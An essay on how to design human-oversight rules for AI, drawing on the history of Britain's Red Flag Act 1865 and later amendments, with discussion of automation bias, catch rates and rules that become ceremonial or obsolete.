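# The Red Flag Act and the design of human-in-the-loop rules for AI

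## What a required human attendant is for

Britain's Locomotive Act 1865, or Red Flag Act, required a person to walk at least sixty yards ahead of every road locomotive, which legally meant any road vehicle not powered by animals. The walker carried a red flag, warned riders and drivers of horses, and signalled the locomotive's driver when to stop. Parliament wrote the rule for heavy steam traction engines, but a version of it still applied when the first motor cars reached British roads about thirty years later.

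An *escort requirement* is a legal duty to have a person accompany, watch or approve a machine that could otherwise operate without that person. Lawmakers now write such requirements for artificial intelligence (AI), and the Red Flag Act raises the question of what the person is supposed to do and how anyone would find out that the job is no longer needed or that nobody is doing it. Human checking of AI is already common, whether or not a law requires it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed AI systems in 26 fields, in which 74% relied mainly on human evaluation and 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

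### In the loop and on the loop

A supermarket self-checkout uses both of the usual forms of human oversight. When a customer scans a bottle of wine, the till stops until an employee has looked at the customer and approved the sale. That employee is a *human in the loop*, someone who must approve or make each decision before it takes effect. The tills complete all other sales by themselves. For those sales the same employee is a *human on the loop*, someone who watches a system that acts by itself and can step in if something looks wrong.

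Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare a person in the loop to a gate and a person on the loop to a switch. Their test is to imagine removing the person. If the process then produces nothing, the person was in the loop. If it continues as before, the person was at most on the loop. The difference can be small in practice. A system that waits for someone's approval before acting has a human in the loop, while one that acts unless someone objects within ten seconds has a human on the loop.

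*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a long study of how law places people in automated decisions, uses "in the loop" more broadly, for anyone who can affect an individual decision, which covers both arrangements. The narrower usage is more helpful for judging a rule, because an inattentive person has a different effect in each position. If the supermarket employee wanders off, the wine stays unsold and the customer complains, but the other tills keep running unsupervised and nobody complains.

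By this test, the flag carrier of 1865 was on the loop. The engine moved without any action by him, and he could signal the driver to stop it. The law required him to be present for the engine to move, but it did not require him to approve each movement.

The practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed almost unanimously that a human in the loop is today's default, and many expected to move to a human on the loop as confidence grew. One, speaking of the energy industry, talked of working out how to "incrementally release the human". Being on the loop may be a harder duty, though it sounds lighter. Baum and Laux point out that watching demands sustained vigilance without the engagement that comes from taking part.

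### The jobs a person can do

Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine reasons for which a lawmaker might want a person in an automated process.

| Role | What the person is there to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix wrong outputs, fit them to the case in hand, or counter a bias | A doctor who knows that the patient refuses blood transfusions, when the program's risk estimate assumes them |
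| Resilience | Take over, or shut the system down, when it breaks | A pilot who takes the controls when the autopilot puts the plane into a dive |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for a decision | An official who explains why a prisoner did not get parole |
| Dignitary | Spare people a weighty decision by machine alone | European limits on fully automated decisions about individuals |
| Accountability | Answer for the outcome | A physician who has the final say over a program's advice |
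| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about the risk | A reviewer who ticks a box |
| Friction | Slow the process | A person who must approve each high-frequency trade |
| Warm body | Keep a job in existence | A trucker whom the rules keep in an automated truck |
| Interface | Connect users with the system | A tax adviser who types a client's details into a program |

Many people who ask for a human decision want the person affected to have a hearing. Such a hearing falls partly under the justificatory role and partly under the dignitary one.

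Crootof and colleagues offer their list of roles as illustrative, and it omits the flag carrier's most visible job, which was warning bystanders. His warnings changed what the people around the machine did, while the listed roles concern people who influence a machine's decisions or present them to others. He also had a resilience role, because he could signal the machine to stop, and a friction role, because he enforced a walking pace, according to Grace's Guide's *1865 Locomotive Act*, a reference page on industrial history.

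One person can hold several conflicting roles. A rule that keeps doctors employed may injure patients if the doctors make the combined system worse. Crootof and colleagues also warn that people tend to defend the warm-body role as error correction, because "the machine makes mistakes" is a better public argument than "this is my living". If mistakes were the real worry, a lawmaker could require a more accurate machine instead, but this framing leaves that option out of the debate.

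### Why a rule has to name the job

Each role requires different powers. According to Crootof and colleagues, someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who gives reasons needs to understand how the machine reached its result, but doesn't need the power to change it. Someone who is there to take the blame may need neither. So a person with no power over the system, who is there just to take the blame, can satisfy a rule that requires only that a person oversee it.

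Crootof and colleagues cite sixteen crashes, identified by the US road-safety regulator, in which Tesla's Autopilot software stopped controlling the car less than a second before impact. The driver was supposed to handle what the software could not, but in under a second could do little except be the person in charge when the car crashed.

If a rule doesn't say what the attendant's job is, an inspector also has nothing to measure. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe two ways to check an oversight rule. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm that the overseer has been trained and knows about the tendency to overtrust machines, and that there is a stop button. Or researchers can have overseers work with the system for a set period and count how many bad outputs they detect and rightly override. The checklist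 is cheap, but an organisation can pass it even if its overseers catch nothing. The trial measures how well overseers catch bad outputs, but it is expensive and its results may not carry over from one workplace to another. Langer and colleagues add that without concrete standards, virtually any arrangement could count as compliant.

Even the trial works only if somebody has specified the attendant's job. Counting detected errors is the right way to evaluate a corrective role, but it doesn't measure whether a benefits claimant got a hearing or whether a pause before each trade calmed a market.

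Whether better machines can make the attendant unnecessary also depends on the attendant's job. A person who corrects errors has less to do as errors become rare, but better performance does not reduce the need for a person to bear responsibility. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* includes a defence case from a country whose law requires human responsibility for lethal decisions, and there no gain in technical capability permits a move to a human on the loop. Crootof and colleagues similarly argue that a society might still want a judge to sentence offenders, for the sake of dignity and reasons, even if a program predicted reoffending better. A lawmaker who wants an oversight rule to loosen as measured performance improves therefore has to say which of the rule's purposes performance can satisfy.

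### Automation bias and the catch rate

People most often expect a human checker to correct errors, but checkers are prone to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output when they should have questioned it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that researchers documented this bias in aviation long before modern AI and have since found it in medicine, hiring and public administration. Its technical, psychological and social causes interact, so warning the checker is unlikely to be enough. The bias is also hard to prove in a given case, because nobody knows what the right decision was for many of the decisions that people oversee.

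The human checker's effect is easier to see over many cases, using the *catch rate*, which is the share of a machine's errors that the checker finds and corrects. If a machine makes 200 errors and the checker corrects 150, the catch rate is 75% and 50 errors get through. This measure fits how *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring, as signal detection in which a person looks for cues of trouble among outputs that are mostly fine. Signal detection also includes a false alarm rate, which matters because a checker who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate but is useless.

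Even conscientious checkers miss errors for two reasons. First, some errors leave no trace in the material they see. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing final outputs cannot reliably catch the errors of systems that act in many steps. Second, people run out of attention, and a system's accuracy without human help does not determine how much human labour it will need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

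Even a high catch rate may not be enough. Michigan's unemployment agency used a program called MIDAS to accuse benefit claimants of fraud and then take money from their wages and tax refunds, with no person involved. As Crootof and colleagues recount, a later audit found that 93% of these accusations were wrong. Where a human reviewer took part, 44% were wrong. The two percentages do not give a catch rate, since the reviewers may have seen different cases. But suppose they saw the same mix and let every true accusation stand. Out of 100 accusations, 93 would be false and 7 true, and the false share would fall to 44% only if the reviewers let through just five or six false ones. They would have caught about 94% of the errors, and nearly half of the people the state accused would still have been innocent. After a class action, Michigan agreed to involve a person in every fraud decision, but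 on these figures it also needed a better program.

### Three ways to fail

An escort requirement can fail in ways that look alike from the outside but need opposite remedies. A requirement is *obsolete* if the human could still do the job but the job no longer needs doing. It is *ceremonial* if the human is present but does not do the job, whether or not the job still needs doing. A requirement can also be removed too early, while the job still needs doing and the human is doing it.

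In an invented town, cameras issue 10,000 parking fines a month, and a by-law requires a clerk to confirm each fine before it goes out. At first the cameras misread 500 number plates a month. The clerk spends a minute on each fine, which adds up to about a month's full-time work, and catches nine in ten errors. The table shows what happens under the by-law in three different futures.

| Situation | Wrong fines issued by the cameras | Catch rate | Wrong fines the clerk cancels | Wrong fines posted | Remedy |
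|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rule works | 500 | 90% | 450 | 50 | Keep it |
| Obsolete | 5 | 90% | 4 or 5 | 0 or 1 | Repeal |
| Ceremonial | 500 | 1% | 5 | 495 | Repair |
| Removed too early | 500 | No clerk | None | 500 | Restoration |

In the case where the check has become obsolete, the town has bought better cameras. The clerk is as careful as ever, but a month of checking now spares only four or five drivers a fine that they could have had cancelled with a phone call. Repealing the requirement is sensible here, but it might not be for a machine that measures out chemotherapy, because the decision depends on how much harm an error does and how much the checker costs.

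In the ceremonial case the cameras are as bad as ever, but the town has given the clerk other duties and left her four seconds per fine. She clicks "confirm". *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) says that a gate people pass routinely "supplies no oversight at all". It may be worse than none, because the town can tell an angry driver that a member of staff checked the fine. Gaube and colleagues call this an illusion of control, in which people have the responsibility to prevent harm without the means. Repealing the by-law would save a little money but leave the 495 wrong fines in place. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, indicate what a repair has to supply: causal power, epistemic access and self-control. The clerk needs a button that actually cancels the fine, the photograph on her screen with time to look at it,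 and a workload that lets her act on her decision. If the cameras had improved as well, the by-law would be both ceremonial and obsolete, and there would be no point in repairing it.

In the last case, the town tried its new cameras during a dry summer, counted five errors a month and abolished the clerk's check. Winter mud on the number plates then brought back the 500 errors. The town has to restore the clerk, at least until the cameras can cope with mud, but it may be slow to notice the problem because she also counted the errors.

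Nobody can tell from the clerk's own records whether her role is obsolete or ceremonial. She cancels about five fines a month in both cases, which could mean either that the cameras are excellent or that she isn't paying attention. To find out, somebody else has to recheck a random sample of the fines that went out. Rechecking 200 would turn up about ten wrong fines if her role is ceremonial and probably none if it is obsolete.

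Lawmakers have two standard devices for rules that may outlive their purpose. A *sunset clause* ends a rule on a set date unless the legislature renews it. A *review clause* requires a named body to re-examine a rule at a set time or event, without ending it. Neither produces measurements. A sunset clause that took effect during the town's dry summer would have removed the clerk, as the council did, and a review body with only her log could not have told which failure had occurred.

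## How the walking attendant became law, 1861 to 1865

Most road locomotives in Britain around 1860 were traction engines, which hauled heavy loads along ordinary roads or powered farm machinery. In 1857 one pulled a train of loaded wagons 85 miles in about three days. The Earl of Caithness, who drove such engines, told the House of Lords in 1861 that he had watched one haul the crankshaft of the warship *Black Prince* from the factory where it was made. Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament, gives the weight of the shaft and its truck as 38 tons.

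Farmers wanted the engines mainly for ploughing. One or two engines stood at the edge of a field and dragged a plough across it on a steel rope, which was faster and better than ploughing with horses or oxen. Contractors owned the engines and took them from farm to farm, so the engines made many short trips by road.

Other road users found the engines alarming. An engine could take up eight feet of a lane twelve or fourteen feet wide. It had a prominent chimney, burned coal and let out its steam in loud blasts, although the builders of steam carriages in the 1830s had known how to muffle theirs. The main danger was that an engine would frighten a horse, which could then throw its rider or overturn a carriage.

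### A law about tolls

The 1861 Act began as an attempt to help steam engines on the roads. They were already legal, but many main roads were turnpikes, where local trusts charged tolls, and some trusts charged steam far more than horses. Caithness, who introduced the bill in the Lords, cited a Manchester man's trial in which an engine carried coal about seven miles. Haulage cost 2 shillings a ton by steam and 3 shillings and sixpence by horse, but tolls added 4 shillings a ton for the engine and only threepence-halfpenny for horses. With tolls included, steam cost over 2 shillings a ton more.

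The *Locomotive Act 1861* tied the tolls for locomotives to those for horse-drawn vehicles and set some rules in return. An engine needed at least two people to drive it, and a third if it pulled more than two wagons, but nobody had to walk in front. The speed limit was ten miles an hour on the open road and five in towns and villages.

Caithness pointed people who feared the engines to a safeguard that became section 5 of the *Locomotive Act 1861*. It let a Secretary of State prohibit or restrict locomotives in any district where he thought them "dangerous or inconvenient to the Public". He could later revoke or alter his order, and anyone who broke it faced a fine of up to £10. The Earl of Eglinton thought this too weak and wanted town authorities and Scottish sheriffs to have the same power. In practice, section 5 proved the harshest part of the Act.

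### Steam ploughs that could move only at night

In his 2020 history of the 1865 Act, John Agnew traces how section 5 came to handicap farm engines from 1862 onwards. Under that section, the Home Secretary could issue a *banning order*, which kept road locomotives off a district's roads by day. When local people complained and the magistrates backed them, the Home Secretary, Sir George Grey, asked the county's chief constable to check the facts. If the chief constable confirmed the complaint, Grey considered himself bound to act.

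Grey told the House of Commons in April 1865 that he had never forbidden the engines outright. According to Hansard, he said his orders generally let them travel from ten or eleven at night until six or seven in the morning. He believed the orders had pleased the inhabitants, but he thought the farmers' complaint was reasonable because their engines had to keep moving from farm to farm.

Night work was perhaps tolerable for a haulier, but hardly for a ploughman. Agnew explains that under a daytime ban, a ploughing engine could not use the road even to move between fields. Lord Kinnaird, who owned two engines, told the Lords that it was difficult to get one into a field in the dark. His farms were five miles apart, and he said he would have to give up his engines if anyone enforced such hours on him. In Kent, he said, the police had threatened fines for any engine that merely crossed a turnpike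 by day.

The orders were easy to obtain. Agnew describes two that a minority secured, one at Eastry in Kent and another in Yorkshire. The chief constable reportedly supported the Yorkshire order, but a report in the *Leeds Mercury* expressed doubt that he had ever seen a traction engine. Section 5 did not require the Home Secretary to weigh the danger against what a ban would cost the farmers. However, he could adapt an order to a particular district and cancel it when conditions changed, an advantage the later rule lacked.

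Engine owners and farmers campaigned against the bans, and in February 1865 a deputation that included Thomas Aveling, an engine maker from Kent, went to see Grey. On 9 March three MPs, Edward Holland, Sir Edward Dering and Sir John Hay, obtained leave to bring in a bill. Hansard gives its purpose as the further regulation of locomotives "for agricultural and other purposes". Holland took charge of the bill in the Commons.

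### The bargain

The bill replaced the Home Secretary's power to ban locomotives with fixed precautions on every road. According to Hansard, the Earl of Hardwicke, who introduced it in the Lords, said that people had appealed to the Home Secretary so often that they had almost put a stop to "a valuable mode of traction". An official note to the *Locomotive Act 1861* records that section 2 of the 1865 Act repealed the old sections on banning orders, crews and speeds together.

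| Subject | 1861 Act | 1865 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Crew | Two, plus one with more than two wagons | Three, plus one with more than two wagons |
| Person in front | None | One of the three, on foot with a red flag, at least sixty yards ahead |
| Speed in the country | 10 mph | 4 mph |
| Speed in towns | 5 mph | 2 mph |
| Largest engine without special permission | 7 feet wide, 12 tons | 9 feet wide, 14 tons |
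| Who could restrict hours of travel | The Home Secretary | Local authorities in towns |

The owners could now travel by day in the country and use bigger engines; the 1861 Act had required special permission for anything over seven feet or twelve tons. In return they had to pay a third person's wages and accept speed limits less than half the old ones. The new limits may have made little difference to the heaviest engines, as the long haul of 1857 had averaged under thirty miles a day. One member, Acton Ayrton, doubted that slowness helped anybody. He almost believed ten miles an hour would be better than two in London, because a slow engine blocked traffic for longer.

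Besides giving warnings and signals, the person in front had to help horses get past the engine, according to the text of the Act reprinted in Mental Floss' *Ridiculous U.K. Traffic Laws of Yore*. His warning was more necessary because the crew was not allowed to sound the whistle for any purpose, since it might frighten horses.

The attendant could stop the locomotive, and so could anybody with a horse, because the driver had to halt at once if they raised a hand. In the terms used for AI oversight, this put every passing rider "on the loop", and a rider had a much stronger reason to pay attention than a hired attendant at the end of a long day.

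Holland made a similar compromise over engines working in fields, where an attendant again became the condition for using them. The existing law kept steam engines at least twenty-five yards from a road unless a screen hid them, and the bill exempted ploughing engines. One supporter said that without the exemption farmers would have to leave a strip of that width unploughed in every field beside a road. Grey objected that an engine so close to a road was always dangerous. Holland then offered to require a person in the road to signal to the engine driver and help horses past, and the Commons agreed.

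Some roads stayed closed to engines by day despite the bargain. Grey had insisted that some authority should keep power over the engines, and the Act gave that power to the towns. Agnew found that Bury St Edmunds, Cambridge, Dover, London and Stoke-upon-Trent had new local orders before the end of 1865. One of these orders let engines move only between three and eight in the morning.

### The argument over sixty yards

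When the Commons went through the bill on 26 April 1865, the clause already required a person to precede the engine by "not less than" sixty yards. Holland, the bill's promoter, asked to add the words "on foot", so that the lookout would have to walk. Members then debated how far ahead he should be.

The lookout had to be well ahead of the engine to warn a fast carriage in a narrow lane, but close enough for the engine driver to see his signals. Edward Fellowes, concerned with warning carriages, proposed a hundred yards. John Hardy agreed, because a carriage in a lane might otherwise be upon the engine before its driver could react. Sir William Miles said that at a hundred yards the engine driver would often not see the man at all, especially near towns.

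Suppose a carriage trots at ten miles an hour towards an engine moving at four. If neither slows down, it reaches the engine about nine seconds after passing a man sixty yards ahead of the engine, and about fifteen seconds after passing a man a hundred yards ahead. The extra six seconds might matter a good deal to somebody with a nervous horse, but they would be no help if the engine driver had lost sight of his lookout round a bend.

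Dering, another promoter, saw that no single distance would suit every road. He said a hundred yards or more might be right on a straight country road, but a shorter distance would often be better in a town or a winding lane. Another member wanted to leave the matter to local authorities. But the bill had to replace a power that Grey had adjusted district by district, and its promoters proposed one rule for the whole country.

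Several members doubted that the lookout was needed. Colonel Sykes called the fear of engines a panic and said that horses took fright more readily at the heaps of stones beside the road. Wykeham Martin produced a certificate from the authorities of Rochester and Chatham stating that engines had used their narrow streets for seven years without an accident. Grey had said earlier in the debate that there had been fatal accidents. Nobody gave a national count of accidents or estimated how many a man on foot would prevent.

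A Mr Warner argued that the real protection was the owner's liability for any accident, and that the makers could deal with the noise. Under this approach, owners would have paid for accidents caused by carelessness and decided for themselves whether a lookout was worth his wages. On Grey's motion, the Commons adopted part of the idea by adding a clause that preserved injured people's right to sue, but it kept the lookout as well.

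Sir John Shelley thought a man a hundred yards ahead might as well be in the next parish. He moved to replace "less" with "more", so that the man would walk not more than sixty yards ahead. The Commons voted 90 to 32 to remove "less". Fellowes still pressed for a hundred yards, although sixty was now a maximum and a larger number would only have let the man walk further ahead. Grey told him the amendment would defeat his own purpose. The House kept "sixty" by 73 votes to 35.

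The first vote had removed the minimum distance altogether. Just before it, Sir Baldwin Leighton had warned that unless the law compelled the attendant to go ahead, he would usually be found chatting with the man on the engine. Leighton was predicting that the requirement would otherwise become a formality. Under the wording the Commons chose, the attendant could lawfully have walked a few steps in front of the wheels and talked over his shoulder.

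Members also noticed that the clause did not specify whom to punish. George Hunt said it would be unjust to fine an owner who had sent out the right number of people if one of them neglected his duty. Joseph Henley complained that he could not tell who would be responsible for anything. He added that if the clause set a maximum distance, the men would need a string round their wrists to keep them within it.

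### From "not more" to "not less"

According to Hansard, the bill survived a last attempt to defeat it on 15 May, when a Mr Greenwood objected that the engines would ruin narrow country roads. It reached the Lords the next day, where Hansard lists it as bill number 108.

At the second reading in the Lords, Hardwicke said that one of the crew must always be sixty yards ahead. The Earl of Carnarvon pointed out that the clause actually required the man to be no *more* than sixty yards ahead, so he might be only five or ten yards ahead and unable to prevent an accident. Carnarvon also thought the £5 penalty too small and expected breaches to be very hard to prove. His main complaint was that the bill gave up the Home Secretary's power to ban the engines, which he regarded as one of the most valuable safeguards in the existing law.

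Caithness approved of a man walking sixty yards ahead, but his own experience suggested that the man was hardly necessary. He had driven an engine about 160 miles, from Inverness to John o' Groats, without frightening a single horse. He described a duty that the driver, already on the engine, could carry out: if he shut off the steam when he saw a horse ahead, "that would be all that was required".

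The peers sent the bill to a select committee, a small group, for detailed examination. Kinnaird protested that most of those on the proposed list had spoken against the bill or opposed it in private, and that somebody had removed names he had suggested. According to Hansard, Carnarvon denied packing the committee. The House then added the four peers Kinnaird had asked for. Hansard also records that the committee had been sitting all day on 15 June and that the bill came back the next day with a new number, 164.

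The Act became law on 5 July 1865. It required the attendant to walk "not less than" sixty yards ahead and to carry "a Red Flag constantly displayed". The distance therefore changed after Carnarvon's speech in May, most likely in the select committee. Carnarvon sat on the committee and had made exactly this objection, and the new number suggests that the committee had amended the bill. The change may instead have come at a later stage in the Lords.

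The origin of the flag is harder to trace. No speaker mentioned one in the Commons debate on the clause or at the second reading in the Lords, where Carnarvon described the man as signalling with his hand. This is weak evidence that the bill had no flag at that point, because the final Act includes a hand signal as well as a flag. A flag would have made sense once the peers restored the minimum distance, because it would have partly addressed Miles's worry that the engine driver could not see a man so far off.

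### Who lobbied for the Act?

A popular account blames the Act on steam's competitors. Marsden (2015), in *Rhodri Marsden's Interesting Objects*, a column in *The Independent*, wrote that it followed "intense lobbying" by the operators of horse-drawn carriages and the railways. The column gives no source. Other versions rely on A. J. Smith's 1999 book on privatised infrastructure, published more than 130 years after the events.

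The competitors did have a motive. Caithness told the Lords that hauling goods by horse cost ten times as much as hauling them by engine, which would have worried any carrier who believed him. There had also been open hostility a generation earlier, when steam carriages competed for passengers. According to Agnew, Walter Hancock's carriage made 158 trips between the City of London and Paddington or Islington in about a month of 1836, carrying 2,980 people. In 1833, a court convicted the driver of a Paddington horse omnibus of "wantonly damaging" one of Hancock's vehicles.

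Road authorities could do more harm than a rival driver. Caithness described how local authorities had covered the road between Paisley and Glasgow with several inches of broken stone to stop a steam carriage run by the engineer John Scott Russell. The stone wore out two pairs of wheels on every journey, and Russell gave up. The motive for the tolls of the 1830s on the road from Gloucester to Cheltenham is less clear. Agnew says that the turnpike trust may have feared damage to its road, or the loss of the tolls on horse traffic that paid for its upkeep. In either case the trust would have been acting for itself and not on behalf of the coach owners, although the second motive would have given it a shared interest with them.

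All this concerns passenger carriages, some thirty years before the Red Flag Act. In the surviving debates from 1865, no member or peer spoke on behalf of a railway or coaching business. Railways came up only as a comparison, for instance when Caithness remarked that horses beside a railway line were not frightened by the trains.

The opposition recorded in Hansard came from people with land, horses and roads to protect. Greenwood worried that small ratepayers would have to pay for worn-out roads. Carnarvon and Viscount Melville wanted to keep the Home Secretary's power over the engines. Kinnaird said that one peer had threatened to evict any tenant who used an engine near a road, which is better evidence of pressure on farmers than anything said about the railways in the debates.

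The popular account is also wrong about the purpose of the bill, which was to ease restrictions on steam engines. Before it passed, a few complaints and a chief constable's report could keep the engines off a district's roads all day, so a railway company or coach owner who wanted to suppress them had good reason to let the bill fail. The lobbying that Agnew documents came from engine owners and farmers who wanted the bans lifted. Their allies in Parliament introduced the bill, and it already required a man to walk sixty yards in front when the Commons first debated the clause.

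Railway directors may have lobbied peers privately without Hansard recording it. The published debates do not cover the stage at which the distance, and perhaps the flag, took their final form, and Earl Granville had complained in 1861 that select committees shut out the public. A letter or minute showing railway influence on the wording may yet be found. On the present evidence, the machine's supporters offered the walking attendant as a concession, and the machine's opponents in the Lords probably made the terms stricter.

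## How the attendant became a formality, 1865 to 1895

In June 1871, six years after the Red Flag Act, the Earl of Dunmore asked the House of Lords to abolish the requirement for a man with a flag. According to Hansard, Dunmore called the flagman "a positive nuisance" who frightened horses that might otherwise have passed the engine quietly. His bill would also have doubled the speed limits, to four miles an hour in towns and eight in the country. He argued that the existing limits made the engines noisier, because at low speed the boiler produced too much steam and the driver had to let it out. The Earl of Morley, who wanted a select committee to examine the bill, agreed with him about the flag. The bill never became law.

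### What the 1873 committee heard

A House of Commons select committee took up the question in 1873. *Locomotives on Roads*, a description of the committee's report by the bookseller Elton Engineering Books, lists many of the witnesses, including Thomas Aveling, the engine maker who had lobbied the Home Secretary in 1865; a partner in the Leeds engine firm Fowler; an Aberdeen mill owner who carried his corn and flour by steam; and two men who each ran large numbers of farm engines. The committee also heard from district surveyors, turnpike clerks and farmers. It recommended abolishing the flag and raising the speed limits, but Parliament did neither at the time.

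In June 1877 Colonel Chaplin introduced a private member's bill based largely on the committee's report. One MP objected that 12 of the committee's 15 witnesses had an interest in making or promoting the engines. According to Hansard, he did not accuse them of bias but wanted the House to keep this in mind. The names in the bookseller's description make his count plausible.

The objection weakens some of the evidence more than the rest. Chaplin admitted that the witnesses had contradicted each other about horses, but he said that even opponents of the engines had conceded that horses soon got used to the sight and sound of them. The makers' interests can't explain that concession.

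The evidence against the flag is weaker. Chaplin said the committee had heard that the flag frightened horses "to a considerable extent", but he didn't say who had told them, and owners who had to pay the flag carrier had an obvious reason to call him harmful. Another member, Mr Beach, replied that the flag was only a signal to people approaching and that nobody waved it as those people passed. No speaker mentioned a comparison of how horses behaved with and without the flag, although a rough one would have needed only a few engines and a week on a busy road.

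### A rag on a stick

Chaplin's bill would have replaced the flag with a red band round the attendant's hat, marked "Locomotive" in white letters. A member from a Yorkshire manufacturing town thought this ridiculous, because nobody would notice a hat band in a crowded street. He also repeated a complaint that the red flag had often become "a coloured rag on a little stick".

The complaint is second-hand, and he gave no places or numbers. But he did not object to the flag himself, so he had little reason to make it sound absurd. If the complaint was accurate, many owners were obeying the letter of the Act while giving riders very little to see. Another member proposed fixing two of the dummy grey horses from harness makers' shops to the front of each engine, which he believed would satisfy the real horses.

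Members spent much more of the debate on who should pay for the roads. One said that maintaining a road had cost £23 a mile before a locomotive began to use it and now cost £119. Turnpike trusts were closing, so the tolls that had paid for repairs were disappearing.

The minister responsible, George Sclater-Booth, headed the Local Government Board, which supervised local authorities. He said he had already prepared a bill on road locomotives but wanted Parliament to create a uniform road authority first, which he saw no prospect of that session. Another member complained that governments had promised a highways bill year after year and always postponed it. Chaplin withdrew his bill. The requirement for a flag carrier therefore remained in force in 1877, mainly because the government had not settled who should run the roads.

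### "Little more than a solemn farce"

The relevant clause of Sclater-Booth's own bill came up for debate on 9 July 1878. It kept the crew of three but abolished the flag and moved the third man from sixty yards ahead of the engine to a place beside it. Colonel Beaumont wanted to remove him altogether. According to Hansard, he said the flagman's job seemed to be to frighten the horses first and help them afterwards. In his best-known phrase, he called it "little more than a solemn farce" to employ a man to walk beside an engine on country roads where people knew the engines and hardly looked up as they passed.

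Beaumont thought this was true in five cases out of six, though he gave no source for the figure. He also predicted that the man would usually ride on the engine or one of its wagons. Sir Baldwin Leighton had predicted nearly the same thing in 1865 if the law did not require the attendant to go ahead of the engine. Beaumont said that when a horse needed help, the driver could stop and one of the two men on board could jump down.

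He was claiming both that people and horses had got used to the engines, which would make the attendant unnecessary, and that the attendant rode on a wagon, which would make him a formality. On roads where horses still took fright, the remedy for the second problem would have been to make him walk. Whether the attendant was still needed probably varied by district. In the 1877 debate, one member had said that traction engines were nearly as common as carriers' carts in Kent, but that Warwickshire had very few.

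Beaumont's plan allowed for such differences by cutting the crew to two and letting local authorities order a third man where they saw fit. Sclater-Booth replied that a crew of two would be reasonable if there were some provision for exceptional circumstances, but that it was "almost impossible to say" when a third or fourth man would be needed. The only local body available under the Act was the county authority, and he did not think anyone could expect it to provide for such cases. He therefore kept the third man on every journey, including those for which he accepted that two might be enough.

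Sclater-Booth was reasonably worried that engines would face different rules in each county. Earlier in the sitting he had called this intolerable, and Beaumont himself had warned that local discretion would cause endless difficulties. But later the same day Sclater-Booth accepted in principle an amendment that let counties regulate engines on dangerous roads and bridges. Mr Gregory, who moved it, had listed narrowness and steepness among the dangers. Nobody suggested requiring the third man only on roads below a certain width, though a county that could judge whether a lane was too narrow for an engine could presumably have judged whether it needed a lookout.

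The Commons rejected Beaumont's amendment without a formal vote. Gregory then objected to the clause for the opposite reason, because he wanted to keep the man sixty yards ahead. He said that without a warning, a carriage turning out of a narrow road might come face to face with an engine. Sir Andrew Lusk said that on some roads in his part of the country, a carriage could not get past an engine unless somebody went ahead.

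This argument applied even to calm horses, which could not pull a carriage through a gap that was too small for it. Alexander Beresford Hope did not consider the flag essential, but he asked the House to keep the lookout, its "protecting angel walking on in front". He said it was more sensible to have a man ahead who could prevent a carriage from getting stuck than a man beside the engine who could only help it out afterwards.

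The House voted by 185 to 76 to keep Sclater-Booth's clause, with no flag and the man beside the engine.

### Twenty yards ahead, without a flag

Parliament changed the clause again before the bill became law, either later in the Commons or in the Lords. Section 29 of the *Highways and Locomotives (Amendment) Act 1878* required the third man to walk at least twenty yards ahead, a third of the old distance. The side that lost in July had therefore regained a man in front. The section applied only to England.

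| Attendant's position and duties | 1865 Act | Clause approved in July 1878 | 1878 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | At least 60 yards ahead | Beside the engine | At least 20 yards ahead |
| Carry a red flag | Yes | No | No |
| Warn riders and drivers of horses | Yes | No | No |
| Signal the engine driver to stop | Yes | No | No |
| Help horses past | Yes | If needed | If needed |

The new wording put the man back in front of the engine but did not restore the duties that had justified putting him there, which were to warn people and signal to the driver. His one remaining duty was to help horses past, which he could have done at least as well from beside the engine.

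Twenty yards also gave little warning. A trotting carriage would reach the engine about three seconds after passing the man, rather than nine under the old rule. Twenty yards was only a minimum, so a conscientious attendant could still walk further ahead and look round the bends. But an attendant who walked twenty yards ahead without watching the road still complied with the law, unless a horse needed his help.

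Some counties continued to require a flag, although this exceeded their powers. They did so through section 31, which let county authorities make byelaws "for regulating the use of locomotives upon any highway". West Sussex even required a second man with a flag to walk behind. Sclater-Booth had wanted to spare engine owners local variation, but these byelaws introduced some. They made the rule stricter and did not free any familiar road from the attendant.

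By the 1890s even an MP could be mistaken about the rule. In May 1895 Dadabhai Naoroji asked the government about electric and petroleum vehicles, which he said must have three attendants, including one in front with a red flag. Parliament had ended the national requirement for a flag in England in 1878, but Hansard records no correction from the minister who answered.

### Renewed every year

The Red Flag Act was temporary. In 1871 Earl Grey (not the Home Secretary of 1865) told the Lords he hoped they would refuse to renew the Act if Dunmore's bill failed. The 1873 committee recommended replacing the Act with a permanent one. In the 1877 debate a member complained that the government was passing a kind of "Act of indemnity" for the engines every year.

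The amended rule also had what would now be called a sunset clause. Section 33 of the 1878 Act kept Part II, which contained the attendant's new duties, in force only as long as the 1865 Act continued.

Parliament renewed such laws in batches, by listing them in the schedule to an expiring laws continuance bill. Hansard's record of the debate on the bill of 14 August 1878 indicates how little a renewal could involve. Members argued at some length about two inspectors of salmon fisheries. Parliament had appointed them for one year and then renewed their posts annually. One speaker said they now had little or nothing to do. Another member discussed corruption at elections and the illegal hiring of cabs to carry voters.

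When the House reached the schedule, a member moved to add the words "as far as not repealed" to the entry for "the Locomotive Act", almost certainly the Act of 1865. The new highways bill was about to repeal parts of that Act. Someone asked what would happen if the two bills received royal assent in the wrong order, and the House then agreed to the change. Nobody mentioned horses, accidents or the attendant. The Commons passed the amended bill that day because waiting would have prolonged the session.

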